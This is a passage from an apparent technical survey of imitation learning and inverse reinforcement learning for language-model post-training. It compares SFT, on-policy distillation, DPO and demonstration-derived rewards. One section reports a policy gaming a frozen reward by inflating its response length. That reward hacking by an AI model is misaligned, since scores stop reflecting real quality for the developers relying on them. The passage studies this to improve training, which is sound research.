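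DAgger asks the expert for the right action in states that the learner has reached, which improves the bound on the loss if mistakes are recoverable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the bound then grows with μT instead of T², where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. For a driver who can always get back on the route within a minute, μ is small and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the trip, T. But if one wrong turn can lead over a cliff, μ is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of cloning.

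Researchers still apply the quadratic argument to language models. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models to operate websites, cites it as a reason to collect supervision in the states the student itself reaches.

### Why length need not matter

The quadratic bound is for a fixed error rate and the worst-case distribution of errors. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 over sequences of 1,000 steps could mean that 63% of sequences contain an error, or that one sequence in 1,000 is wrong from start to finish and the rest are perfect. The second policy is far better, but a loss that counts wrong steps is the same for both. The SFT loss, by contrast, is the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, summed over its tokens, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole sequences.

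Foster and colleagues used this to prove a guarantee that does not mention length. The key step is easiest to see for an expert that always takes the same action in a given state. They compare learner and expert by the probability that the two disagree anywhere in a sequence. Until the first disagreement both are in the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is in control. A low error rate on the expert's sequences therefore carries over to the learner's sequences without amplification. The learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

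8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, R is the largest possible total reward and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then R is 1. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the response has ten tokens or ten thousand. (A real network has far more than a million settings, so the number only illustrates the formula.)

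People answer the same question in many ways, so the expert behind a set of written demonstrations is random. The guarantee is then weaker, improving only with the square root of n. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a form of it that limits the shortfall in the same example to at most 0.058, still regardless of length. Foster and colleagues also prove that no online method can improve on their guarantees in all cases without further assumptions.

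The result depends on four conditions. The expert must be realisable, and training must use the log loss. The policy must share its parameters across steps, as a transformer does, because otherwise the number of candidate policies grows with length. The total reward must also be bounded. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with length and so does the shortfall. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled for length, the shortfall stayed flat or fell as episodes got longer. Simplified experiments on language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

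Zeng and colleagues note that this theory assumes training finds the exact minimum of the SFT loss, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. They know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance. The quadratic bound covers errors from any source, including this one, so the two results are compatible. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) lists them side by side as results for different losses. Anyone who cites the quadratic bound against SFT has to explain why the student would keep making errors at a fixed rate, and the most likely reason is that it cannot represent the expert's policy.

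### When the student cannot represent the expert

Suppose the expert writes AA half the time and BB half the time, and the student has to choose each token independently. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, so the student learns to give A and B equal probability at both positions. It then writes AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each, so half its outputs are sequences the expert never writes. More demonstrations would not help, because this student already minimises the SFT loss. A student that always wrote AA would have an infinite loss, because it gives BB zero probability.

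The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the student ever writes AB or BA. The student that minimizes it therefore always writes AA or always writes BB. All its outputs are right, but it never gives one of the expert's two answers. A student that could remember its first token would match the expert exactly under either divergence.

The difference grows with sequence length. If the expert writes either ten As or ten Bs, the SFT student produces one of those two sequences only 0.2% of the time, while the reverse-KL student always does. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this kind of error amplification is general. They measure how many times further from the expert a trained model can be than the best model available to the student. For SFT, this factor grows at least in proportion to length, and in the worst case it is infinite.

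Training on the student's own outputs does not by itself solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a modified loss can keep the factor roughly proportional to length, but that no loss that sums separate terms for each token, including those used in common online imitation methods, can do better. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, avoids the growth using only the expert's data, but it requires solving a min-max problem that is impractical at scale. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth altogether, even for a simplified linear model of text.

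These results concern distance from the expert's distribution, which may matter little to the user. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. Their accuracy on competition mathematics differed by only 5.5 percentage points, even though the difference in their response lengths alone implies that their output distributions were at least 30% apart, where 100% means no overlap.

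### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* trains a student model π to minimize the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π_E) from a stronger model, the teacher π_E. The student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability of each token in it. This training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and the teacher's log-probability as the reward. AIRL recovers the same reward from demonstrations once its learner matches the expert. When the teacher's probabilities are available, the reward can be computed directly, without a discriminator. Human writers and many commercial models provide only text, which is one reason for the adversarial versions of distillation.

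Zhang and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when the expert is realisable. To guarantee realisability, they trained a model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then returned to the original model and taught it to imitate the trained one. They did this for three tasks:

- Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.
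- GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.
- DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 harder mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tests on MATH and the AIME competition.

SFT matched the expert on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. But SFT fell well short of the expert in both cases where the demonstrations came from elsewhere. The Countdown student trained on bare solutions, and the GSM8K student trained on responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems.

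The experiment is good evidence that SFT has no inherent disadvantage on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that realisability explains the difference, because the reinforcement-learning expert was also close to the student's starting point, and closeness alone could make it easier to imitate. The researchers ran on-policy distillation only with the realisable experts in this comparison, and they rely on earlier studies and theory for the claim that it has an advantage with stronger teachers.

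Their theory applies even when errors can't compound because the whole response counts as a single action. Suppose the expert solves a problem with a clever shortcut 99% of the time and a long method 1% of the time, and the student can only learn the long method. About ten of every 1,000 demonstrations are then useful to the student. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations any offline method needs can grow in proportion to the ratio of total to useful demonstrations, here 100. An on-policy student can generate the long method itself and learn from the expert's probabilities that it is better than its other attempts. This requires a starting model capable enough to generate a good response sometimes.

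A good expert is not always a good teacher for a weaker student. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a response y to a prompt x into three parts:

score(x, y) = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x).

Here r is the true reward, α is how strongly the score reflects it, h contains the teacher's other preferences, such as brevity, and b depends only on the prompt. On-policy imitation works if the student can't get a high score by raising h at the expense of r. Suppose a student policy's average score is within ε of the best possible, and its average h is at most δ above that of a good reference policy. Then its average reward is at most (ε + δ)/α below the reference policy's.

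Their example is a teacher that aims two units left of and two units above the centre of a target. Any shot above the centre line counts as a success, so the leftward aim is irrelevant. A student that can adjust only the height of its aim learns to aim two units up and succeeds 97.7% of the time. If the student can aim only along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, moving up also means moving right, away from the teacher's aim, so it ends up aiming at the centre and succeeds 50% of the time.

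Real teachers differ in this respect too. On-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average AIME score from 25.0% to 32.8%, whereas another 7-billion-parameter teacher raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on the student's shortfall was smaller for the better teacher, as the theory predicts. However, calculating the bound required the students' scores, so the condition can explain the difference only after training and cannot yet help a developer choose a teacher.

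### Do the model's own samples add information?

RLHF has no expert to represent, yet it usually does better than DPO when both are trained on the same human comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask how this is possible, since fitting a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons and responses sampled from the policy add no new human judgements.

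They first prove that under ideal conditions the extra steps achieve nothing. Suppose the available reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then the log-probability of one of these policies, and reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus returns that policy. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons finds the same policy. With a reference model, the same argument shows that RLHF and DPO give the same result if the policy class contains the relevant optima.

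A similar theorem covers demonstrations. *Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN) has the current model respond to each prompt in the dataset, then applies the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's response as the rejected one. As the model improves, it generates new rejected responses. Like the classical IRL methods, SPIN raises the score of the expert's behaviour relative to the learner's.

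Swamy and colleagues analyse a linear version of SPIN, which maximises the difference between the two scores without passing it through the logistic function. This version has exactly the same expected gradient as SFT. For example, if the model gives response A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, pushing down A when the model samples it lowers the log-odds of A by 0.4 units, and pushing down B raises them by 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The same cancellation happens for any number of responses because their probabilities add up to one, so the model's own samples contribute only noise. SPIN as published keeps the logistic function, which gives more weight to pairs that the model separates poorly, so the theorem does not show that it is equivalent to SFT. It beat SFT only modestly in the Dense-Path experiments, so the practical difference can still be small.

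### Checking and generating

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the advantage of online training in practice. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, and kept online and offline training as similar as they could. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. Both approaches used the DPO loss with the same settings. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair.

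In one test with GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer of the comparisons. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO.

The researchers considered several explanations and found evidence against most of them:

- On-policy samples might be valuable in themselves. But the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO, so this doesn't say where the improvement comes from.
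- Online training might keep the policy closer to the reference model. But both versions used the same penalty, and earlier work found that adding an on-policy KL penalty to DPO does not close the whole gap.
- Extra samples might make optimisation easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training also improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.

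A fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better than policies, was consistent with the results but did not explain why they generalise better. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than rewards built from a policy's token probabilities, and were better at choosing the best of several new summaries.

Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that checking a response can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a checker only has to test whether a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If training finds simple reward models more easily than complicated ones, RLHF only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. DPO's token probabilities work like Q-values, so they have to reflect everything that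 could follow each token. Ng and Russell's classical case for IRL also relies on the reward being simpler than the policy.

Two tests supported this explanation. In the first, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that checking summaries is fairly easy. In the second, the researchers tried to make writing and checking similarly difficult, and the advantage of online training mostly disappeared. It was about one percentage point at most for two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to check. There was no advantage when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, since computing that reward requires the summary itself, which could then be copied.

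Neither result is conclusive. A two-word summary leaves any method less room for improvement, and a reward model can't determine the human summary of a post that wasn't in its training data, so its feedback in the overlap test may just have been poor. All the experiments also use one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues accept that the other factors may contribute, and they expect the gap to disappear with unlimited data.

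### Using the demonstration as a teacher

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score the student's attempts, but a dataset of demonstrations contains only finished answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher. In this method, called *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), the student answers a prompt, and the teacher is given the same prompt with a demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way. At each position in the student's answer, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

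The researchers also interpret the method as IRL. As in DPO, comparing the best policy under a KL penalty with the policy it started from, here the current model π_k, gives the reward. The best policy is unknown, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with demonstration c in its prompt approximates it. Leaving out constants, this gives

r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x).

In SDFT, a response gets a positive reward if seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to give it. The policy gradient for this reward equals the gradient of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, though in practice the forward divergence at each token worked better. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstration is a good choice. But SDFT relies on the model's own interpretation of the demonstration, so if the model misreads it, the reward will be wrong too.

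On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the demonstration for that request in its prompt. The demonstration contains the answer, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. A more informative result is that the teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26.

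Models learned more from SDFT than from SFT in most of the original experiments. After training on facts about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of direct questions and 98% of indirect questions fully correctly, compared with 80% of each for the SFT model. When a reasoning model was trained on medical answers that included no reasoning, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, while SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7%. On the skill-learning tasks, SDFT kept its advantage when the models had up to 128 attempts at each question, so it did more than concentrate probability on answers the model could already give.

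The largest difference between SDFT and SFT was in forgetting. When a model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost much of each skill as soon as training moved to the next. SDFT requires about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as much time. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

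Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the better learning to the absence of compounding errors. They found that training offline on the same teacher's outputs was better than SFT on the demonstrations but worse than SDFT. Realisability could also explain this. The student, unlike the teacher, has not seen the demonstration, so it cannot reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly.

In *iSDFT*, Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four models and got mixed results. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

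| Model | Tool use, SFT | Tool use, SDFT | Science, SFT | Science, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.9 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 58.7 | 55.6 | 52.4 | 66.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 47.4 | 50.5 | 11.2 | 13.6 |

SDFT won five of the eight comparisons, some of them narrowly. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited them equally well, whereas the original study tuned each method separately. The hardest case did not require on-policy training, since InfoSFT, an offline method that gives some demonstration tokens more weight than others, reached 61.9% on science with OLMo3.

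The results on forgetting held up better. Across 48 tests of general ability, the median change after SDFT was a loss of 0.25 points. Khamis and colleagues reduced this to 0.05 with their own version, which limits the teacher's influence at each token and penalizes moving away from the original model. SFT, by contrast, lowered scores on one coding benchmark by an average of 11.9 points.

But forgetting may depend more on the demonstrations than on the training method. In the GSM8K experiment by Zhang and colleagues, SFT lowered the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 0.5 points when the demonstrations came from the realisable expert and by more than 2 points when they came from DeepSeek. A developer who can get demonstrations close to what the student would write may therefore avoid much of the forgetting without generating text during training.

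## Can example answers alone yield a usable reward?

A developer with only a set of good answers has no teacher probabilities or human comparisons for scoring a model's attempts. Several methods build a reward from these answers alone, and optimising that reward often improves a model already trained on them with SFT. The gains vary widely between models and datasets, and in several experiments the only judge was another language model.

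The main difficulty is that a demonstration records an answer without the alternatives to it, whereas a preference comparison records both the preferred response and the rejected one. Zeng and colleagues point out that the standard choice model for demonstrations assumes complete knowledge of the available options. A method that learns from demonstrations alone has to supply the missing options, usually by having a language model write them.

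Most methods then train a classifier to tell positive examples from negative ones and use its output as the reward. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier's log-odds for a response y are

r(y) = log P₊(y) − log P₋(y),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of y among the positives and the negatives. This rewards whatever distinguishes the two groups, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose 60% of demonstrated answers to medical questions use bullet points and 90% give the correct dose, compared with 20% and 80% of the model's own answers. If the two properties are independent, bullet points add 1.8 to the reward and a correct dose adds only 0.8. A bulleted answer with the wrong dose then scores higher than a plain answer with the right one.

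### Choosing what to contrast

Demonstrations usually come from people or from a stronger model, and their wording and formatting differ from those of the model in training. A classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the model's responses may learn mainly these differences in style. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, made an early attempt to solve this problem. They fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained the classifier on only the model's own responses, using the fine-tuned model's responses as positives and the initial model's as negatives. Both sets come from the same network, so the differences between them should mostly reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations. They expected the worst results from contrasting demonstrations with the fine-tuned model's responses, because the two are already similar in quality and differ mainly in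 style.

This choice limits what the reward can contain. A perfect classifier would give each response a reward of log π_SFT(y) − log π_initial(y), which anyone with both models can compute without training a classifier. This is the same as the Dense-Path REINFORCE reward, but with the initial model in place of the halfway one, so it also pushes the model further in the direction of fine-tuning.

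Sun and van der Schaar used the reward for *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This leaves the model's weights unchanged and limits the damage from a faulty reward, because the chosen response always comes from the original model. But the model has to generate N responses each time someone uses it.

They tested the method with GPT-2 on harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on helpfulness, using demonstrations written by GPT-4. In the first evaluation, which used publicly available reward models, the contrast between the initial and SFT models scored higher than the other two. GPT-4 then compared the responses selected by the reward learned from demonstrations with those of the SFT model, and with best-of-N responses chosen by a reward model trained on human preferences. The table gives the percentages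 of wins, ties and losses for the demonstration-based reward.

| Compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Best-of-N with a preference reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |

The reward learned from example answers did better than the preference-trained one on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. However, GPT-4 both wrote the example answers and judged the results, so some of these wins may reflect a bias toward answers that resemble its own. The preference-trained reward model was not trained on GPT-4 answers, which would put it at a disadvantage.

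### Training against the model's own responses

Classical IRL methods compare the expert with the current learner, and update the comparison as the learner improves. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied this idea to fine-tuning. Their problem is that of AIHF without the human comparisons, so the method looks for the reward r whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. They prove that this is equivalent to

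max over r, min over π of (E_demo[r] − E_π[r]) / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward model is trained to score demonstrations above the policy's responses, and the policy is trained to get a high reward while staying close to the reference model.

If the reward can be any function, this method has the same solution as SFT. So does IQ-Learn on text when it uses no discounting or penalty on the reward. The method can differ from SFT only when something restricts the reward or stops training early. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where only the third appears in the demonstrations. SFT gives the third response a probability of 100%. If the reward has to lie between 0 and R, their method gives it e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)), which is 79% when R/β is 2, and gives each of the others about 11%. This is useful if the other two responses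 are good but are missing from a small dataset by chance.

Li and colleagues tested two versions. The explicit version trains a separate reward model and then optimises the policy against it. In principle the two steps alternate, but the experiment ran only one round, so all the negatives came from the starting model. With 10,000 human-preferred responses as demonstrations, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which scored higher than it did after SFT on the same responses. They used a reward model trained on human preferences both to choose the demonstrations and to score the results, so the experiment depended on human comparisons even though the training method did not.

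The implicit version uses the ratio between the policy and its reference as the reward, as DPO does, so it needs no separate reward model. SPIN is a special case that generates new responses less often. With ten rounds of generation, the implicit version raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, already trained with SFT, from 59.5% to 61.0% on six standard benchmarks. SPIN reached 61.0% with two rounds, and the implicit version scored only 60.3% with sixteen. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they measure knowledge and reasoning more than the quality of a reply.

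*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the explicit version to safety. Its method, DR-IRL, trains seven reward models, one for each category of harm, such as insults, crime or invasion of privacy. The demonstrations are refusals that the language model itself wrote to 1,000 harmful instructions per category, each preceded by a few brief reasoning steps. DR-IRL then trains the language model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and scales each reward by an estimate of the task's difficulty.

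The table shows separate results for the two components on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an ordinary reward | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GRPO with the IRL rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| IRL rewards with difficulty scaling | 0.94 | 0.88 |

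The IRL rewards added about 0.08 on each model. On Qwen, most of the improvement came from the scaling, which is unrelated to IRL. The ordinary GRPO run also used a different dataset, so some of the 0.08 gain may come from the data. Cheng and colleagues report that their reward models scored the demonstrated refusal above the model's own reply in 91% of pairs. The reward models were trained to make this distinction, so the result does not show that they can rank two replies from the same model. Every demonstration ends in a refusal, so a reward that favoured any refusal would also do well on these tests.

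### A reward with eight features

A classifier that reads whole responses can use any difference between positives and negatives. Abbeel and Ng avoided this by restricting the reward to a short list of features. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, do the same for language models. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers:

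- Helpfulness and harmlessness, which Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, scores from 1 to 10.
- The proportions of five topics, which a statistical model estimates from the words in the response.
- Length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights and a constant. Abbeel and Ng's method matches only the average of each feature. The squares and products also let the discriminator detect differences in spread and in how features occur together. For example, the commuter who never takes the middle route matches the expert's averages, but that commuter's squared distance on fast roads averages 70, compared with 65 for the expert.

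The features determine what the method can learn. If a demonstrator is careful about drug doses, the policy can learn that care only to the extent that Gemma's helpfulness score reflects it. PARED needs no human comparisons for the task, but it relies on another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

GPT-5.1 wrote all 4,000 demonstrations in the main experiment, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It answered each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. A single policy, based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and conditioned on the audience, answers both groups. Each audience has its own discriminator. Training follows the GAIL loop, with log D as the reward and GRPO updating the policy under a KL penalty. PARED refits the discriminator for every new batch, giving half the weight to recent responses and their matching demonstrations and half to the original data.

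Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained policies' responses with those of the original Qwen model on 400 held-out prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, Wiliński and colleagues counted the pair as a tie and left it out of the win rate.

| Training method | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
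| DPO, demonstration against model response | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

SFT followed by PARED did best, improving on SFT alone for both adults (from 71.9% to 80.1%) and children (from 85.8% to 91.5%). Its lead over DPO is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% for PARED and 78.9–84.7% for DPO) and the judge did not compare the two directly.

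The third row is a control in which the reward is the average of Gemma's two scores, without the demonstrations. Starting from the original model, training on this reward worked as well as PARED, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable there. After SFT, training on this reward made the model worse, while PARED made it better. At that stage the demonstrations seem to supply something the scores lack, such as how long and how cautious an answer for a child should be.

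Closer imitation does not explain the improvement after SFT. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy and the demonstrations on eight features. Training from the original model reduced this distance by 69%. Training from the SFT model produced the best policy in the table but roughly tripled the distance, from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 64.6% when it started from the original model and 65.5% when it started after SFT. SFT did particularly badly for adults, winning 46.9%, while PARED from the original model won 68.2%. A reward with 44 weights needs less data than a network with 3 billion parameters, so PARED may be most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

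The advantage carried over unevenly to other settings. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy, SFT did no better than the original model (a 50.1% win rate), and PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, with the gain mostly in answers for children. But training on Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone reached 75.9%, so the demonstrations made the reward worse on this model. With Qwen, UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED reached 71.7% when started from the original model and 66.6% after SFT, while SFT alone reached 56.1%. Running SFT before PARED, which had helped so much in the main experiment, brought no benefit in this setting.

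### Picking a response and recognising its author

Wiliński and colleagues also tried the reward for best-of-N selection. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compared the highest-reward response with another chosen at random. The highest-reward response won 58.2% of comparisons overall, 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, though the interval for adults includes 50%.

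The gain is small even though the discriminators scored a random demonstration above a random GPT-OSS response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much.

A control experiment suggests another reason. When GPT-5.1 wrote both groups of responses, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one without, the figure fell to 68%, from 87.5% for the two audiences together in the main test. Much of the discriminators' success therefore seems to depend on differences between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS, which do not help rank 16 responses from the same model. Sun and van der Schaar had warned of this problem, and restricting the reward to eight features only partly reduced it.

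### What happens when the reward stops changing

PARED's small set of weights makes it possible to see how a policy exploits the reward. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminators once and froze them, then trained the SFT model as before. Length had a positive weight in both discriminators. During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. For adults, that increase raises the estimated odds that a response is a demonstration about tenfold, ignoring the terms that combine length with other features. By the end, the frozen discriminators scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time, but the policy's win rate against the original model was only 58.1%.

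Refitting the discriminator kept responses from growing much longer. Once the policy's responses are longer than the demonstrations, length helps tell the two apart, so the next discriminator penalises it. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained with a frozen discriminator. The problem was less severe when training started from the original model.

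Removing length from the features solved the problem more simply.

| Features and starting point | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Eight features, after SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven features without length, original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven features without length, after SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

When length was removed from the reward features, training with a frozen reward and no SFT stage gave 83.2%, close to the best result. Refitting and SFT therefore seem to matter in the main experiment largely because length, one of the eight features, is easy to exploit. The judge evaluated the seven-feature policies in a separate batch, but the batches are probably comparable, since an SFT model included in both scored 57.9% in one and 58.0% in the other.

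Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from a style or length that Gemini, the judge, prefers. The seven-feature reward does not directly limit the length of answers, but the poor result for the 1,480-token responses is evidence that the judge does not simply favour longer text. The intervals reflect only the limited number of test prompts, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

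### Matching embeddings

To choose features by hand, a developer must know in advance what matters. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take the features from a language model. Their method, *energy-based fine-tuning* (EBFT), passes each text through a frozen copy of the model being trained. The copy's activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a long list of numbers, the text's *embedding* φ. EBFT trains the model so that, for each prompt, the average embedding of its continuations matches that of the demonstrated text.

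This needs no classifier. If the model samples several continuations of the same prompt, the basic reward for continuation y is

r(y) = 2 φ(y)·φ(y*) − 2 × (average of φ(y)·φ(y′) over the other samples y′),

where y* is the demonstration and the dot product is large for similar embeddings. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. Suppose the expert uses two styles equally often, with embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other. If the model always uses the first style, that style earns 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1 on average, and a sample in the second style would earn 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1. When the model uses each style half the time, both earn zero. As in GAIL, the reward stops favouring any response once the learner matches the expert.

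Generating full responses for every update would be slow, so EBFT has the model write only eight tokens from each of many points in each demonstrated text. A modified attention mask, which controls which tokens the network can use, lets it write these continuations in parallel. Although the model never gets more than eight tokens away from the demonstrated text during training, the match between embeddings also improved for much longer continuations.

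Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with SFT and RLVR on three tasks. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming questions and raw code, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for translation. The RLVR reward was whether the code passed all its tests for programming questions, and the BLEU score for translation. RLVR could not be used on raw code, which has no tests. The table gives each method's best result when the model always picks its most likely next token. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality.

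| Method | Programming questions | Raw code | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4% | 47.3% | 0.644 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 50.4% | 0.717 |
| RLVR | 53.5% | – | 0.697 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 54.8% | 0.725 |

EBFT improved on SFT in all three settings and did about as well as RLVR on programming questions without running any tests during training. RLVR was ahead on some measures. When it started from an SFT model, it solved 52.9% of programming problems with a single random sample, compared with 51.0% for EBFT. It also had the highest BLEU score on translation, where it was trained to maximize BLEU. The programming results are the strongest evidence here that demonstrations contain a usable signal beyond what SFT extracts, because running the code shows whether an answer is right without relying on a judge's taste.

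The source of the signal is less clear. EBFT also predicted held-out programming answers better than SFT, with a loss of 0.207 per token against 0.289, although SFT trains directly to reduce this loss. The SFT run must have stopped short of the best solution or overfitted, so a better-tuned run might have closed some of the gap. The embeddings may also matter less than expected. Replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones hurt performance only modestly, and replacing the network with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the model's short continuations with the demonstrated ones, even in a fairly crude feature space.

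EBFT's reward measures similarity to a particular demonstration, so it can score only answers to prompts that have one. PARED's discriminator can score any response once it has been fitted.

### Pretraining a reward model to recognise policies

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce POLAR in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They collect responses from a large and varied pool of language models, then train a reward model to score two responses to the same prompt higher if they came from the same model than if they came from different ones. GAIL trains a new discriminator for each expert, whereas POLAR trains one discriminator that can compare a response with a reference from any source. When the trained reward model is used, the reference is a good answer to the prompt, and a candidate earns a high reward for resembling it.

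POLAR's pretraining stage needs no human judgements, but it does not show which differences between models matter to people. Dou and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which people rank three responses to each prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. POLAR thus does not learn from demonstrations alone.

The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human preferences on 81.0% of science and mathematics comparisons and 85.5% of creative-writing comparisons, against 54.8% and 57.9% for leading ordinary reward models. Using it for reinforcement learning raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Part of the advantage may come from the reference answer, which an ordinary reward model does not see. A developer who already has demonstrations can supply a reference answer for each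 training prompt, but would still need the human rankings to train the reward model on which departures from the reference are acceptable.

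## Can demonstrations supply a reward for each step of reasoning?

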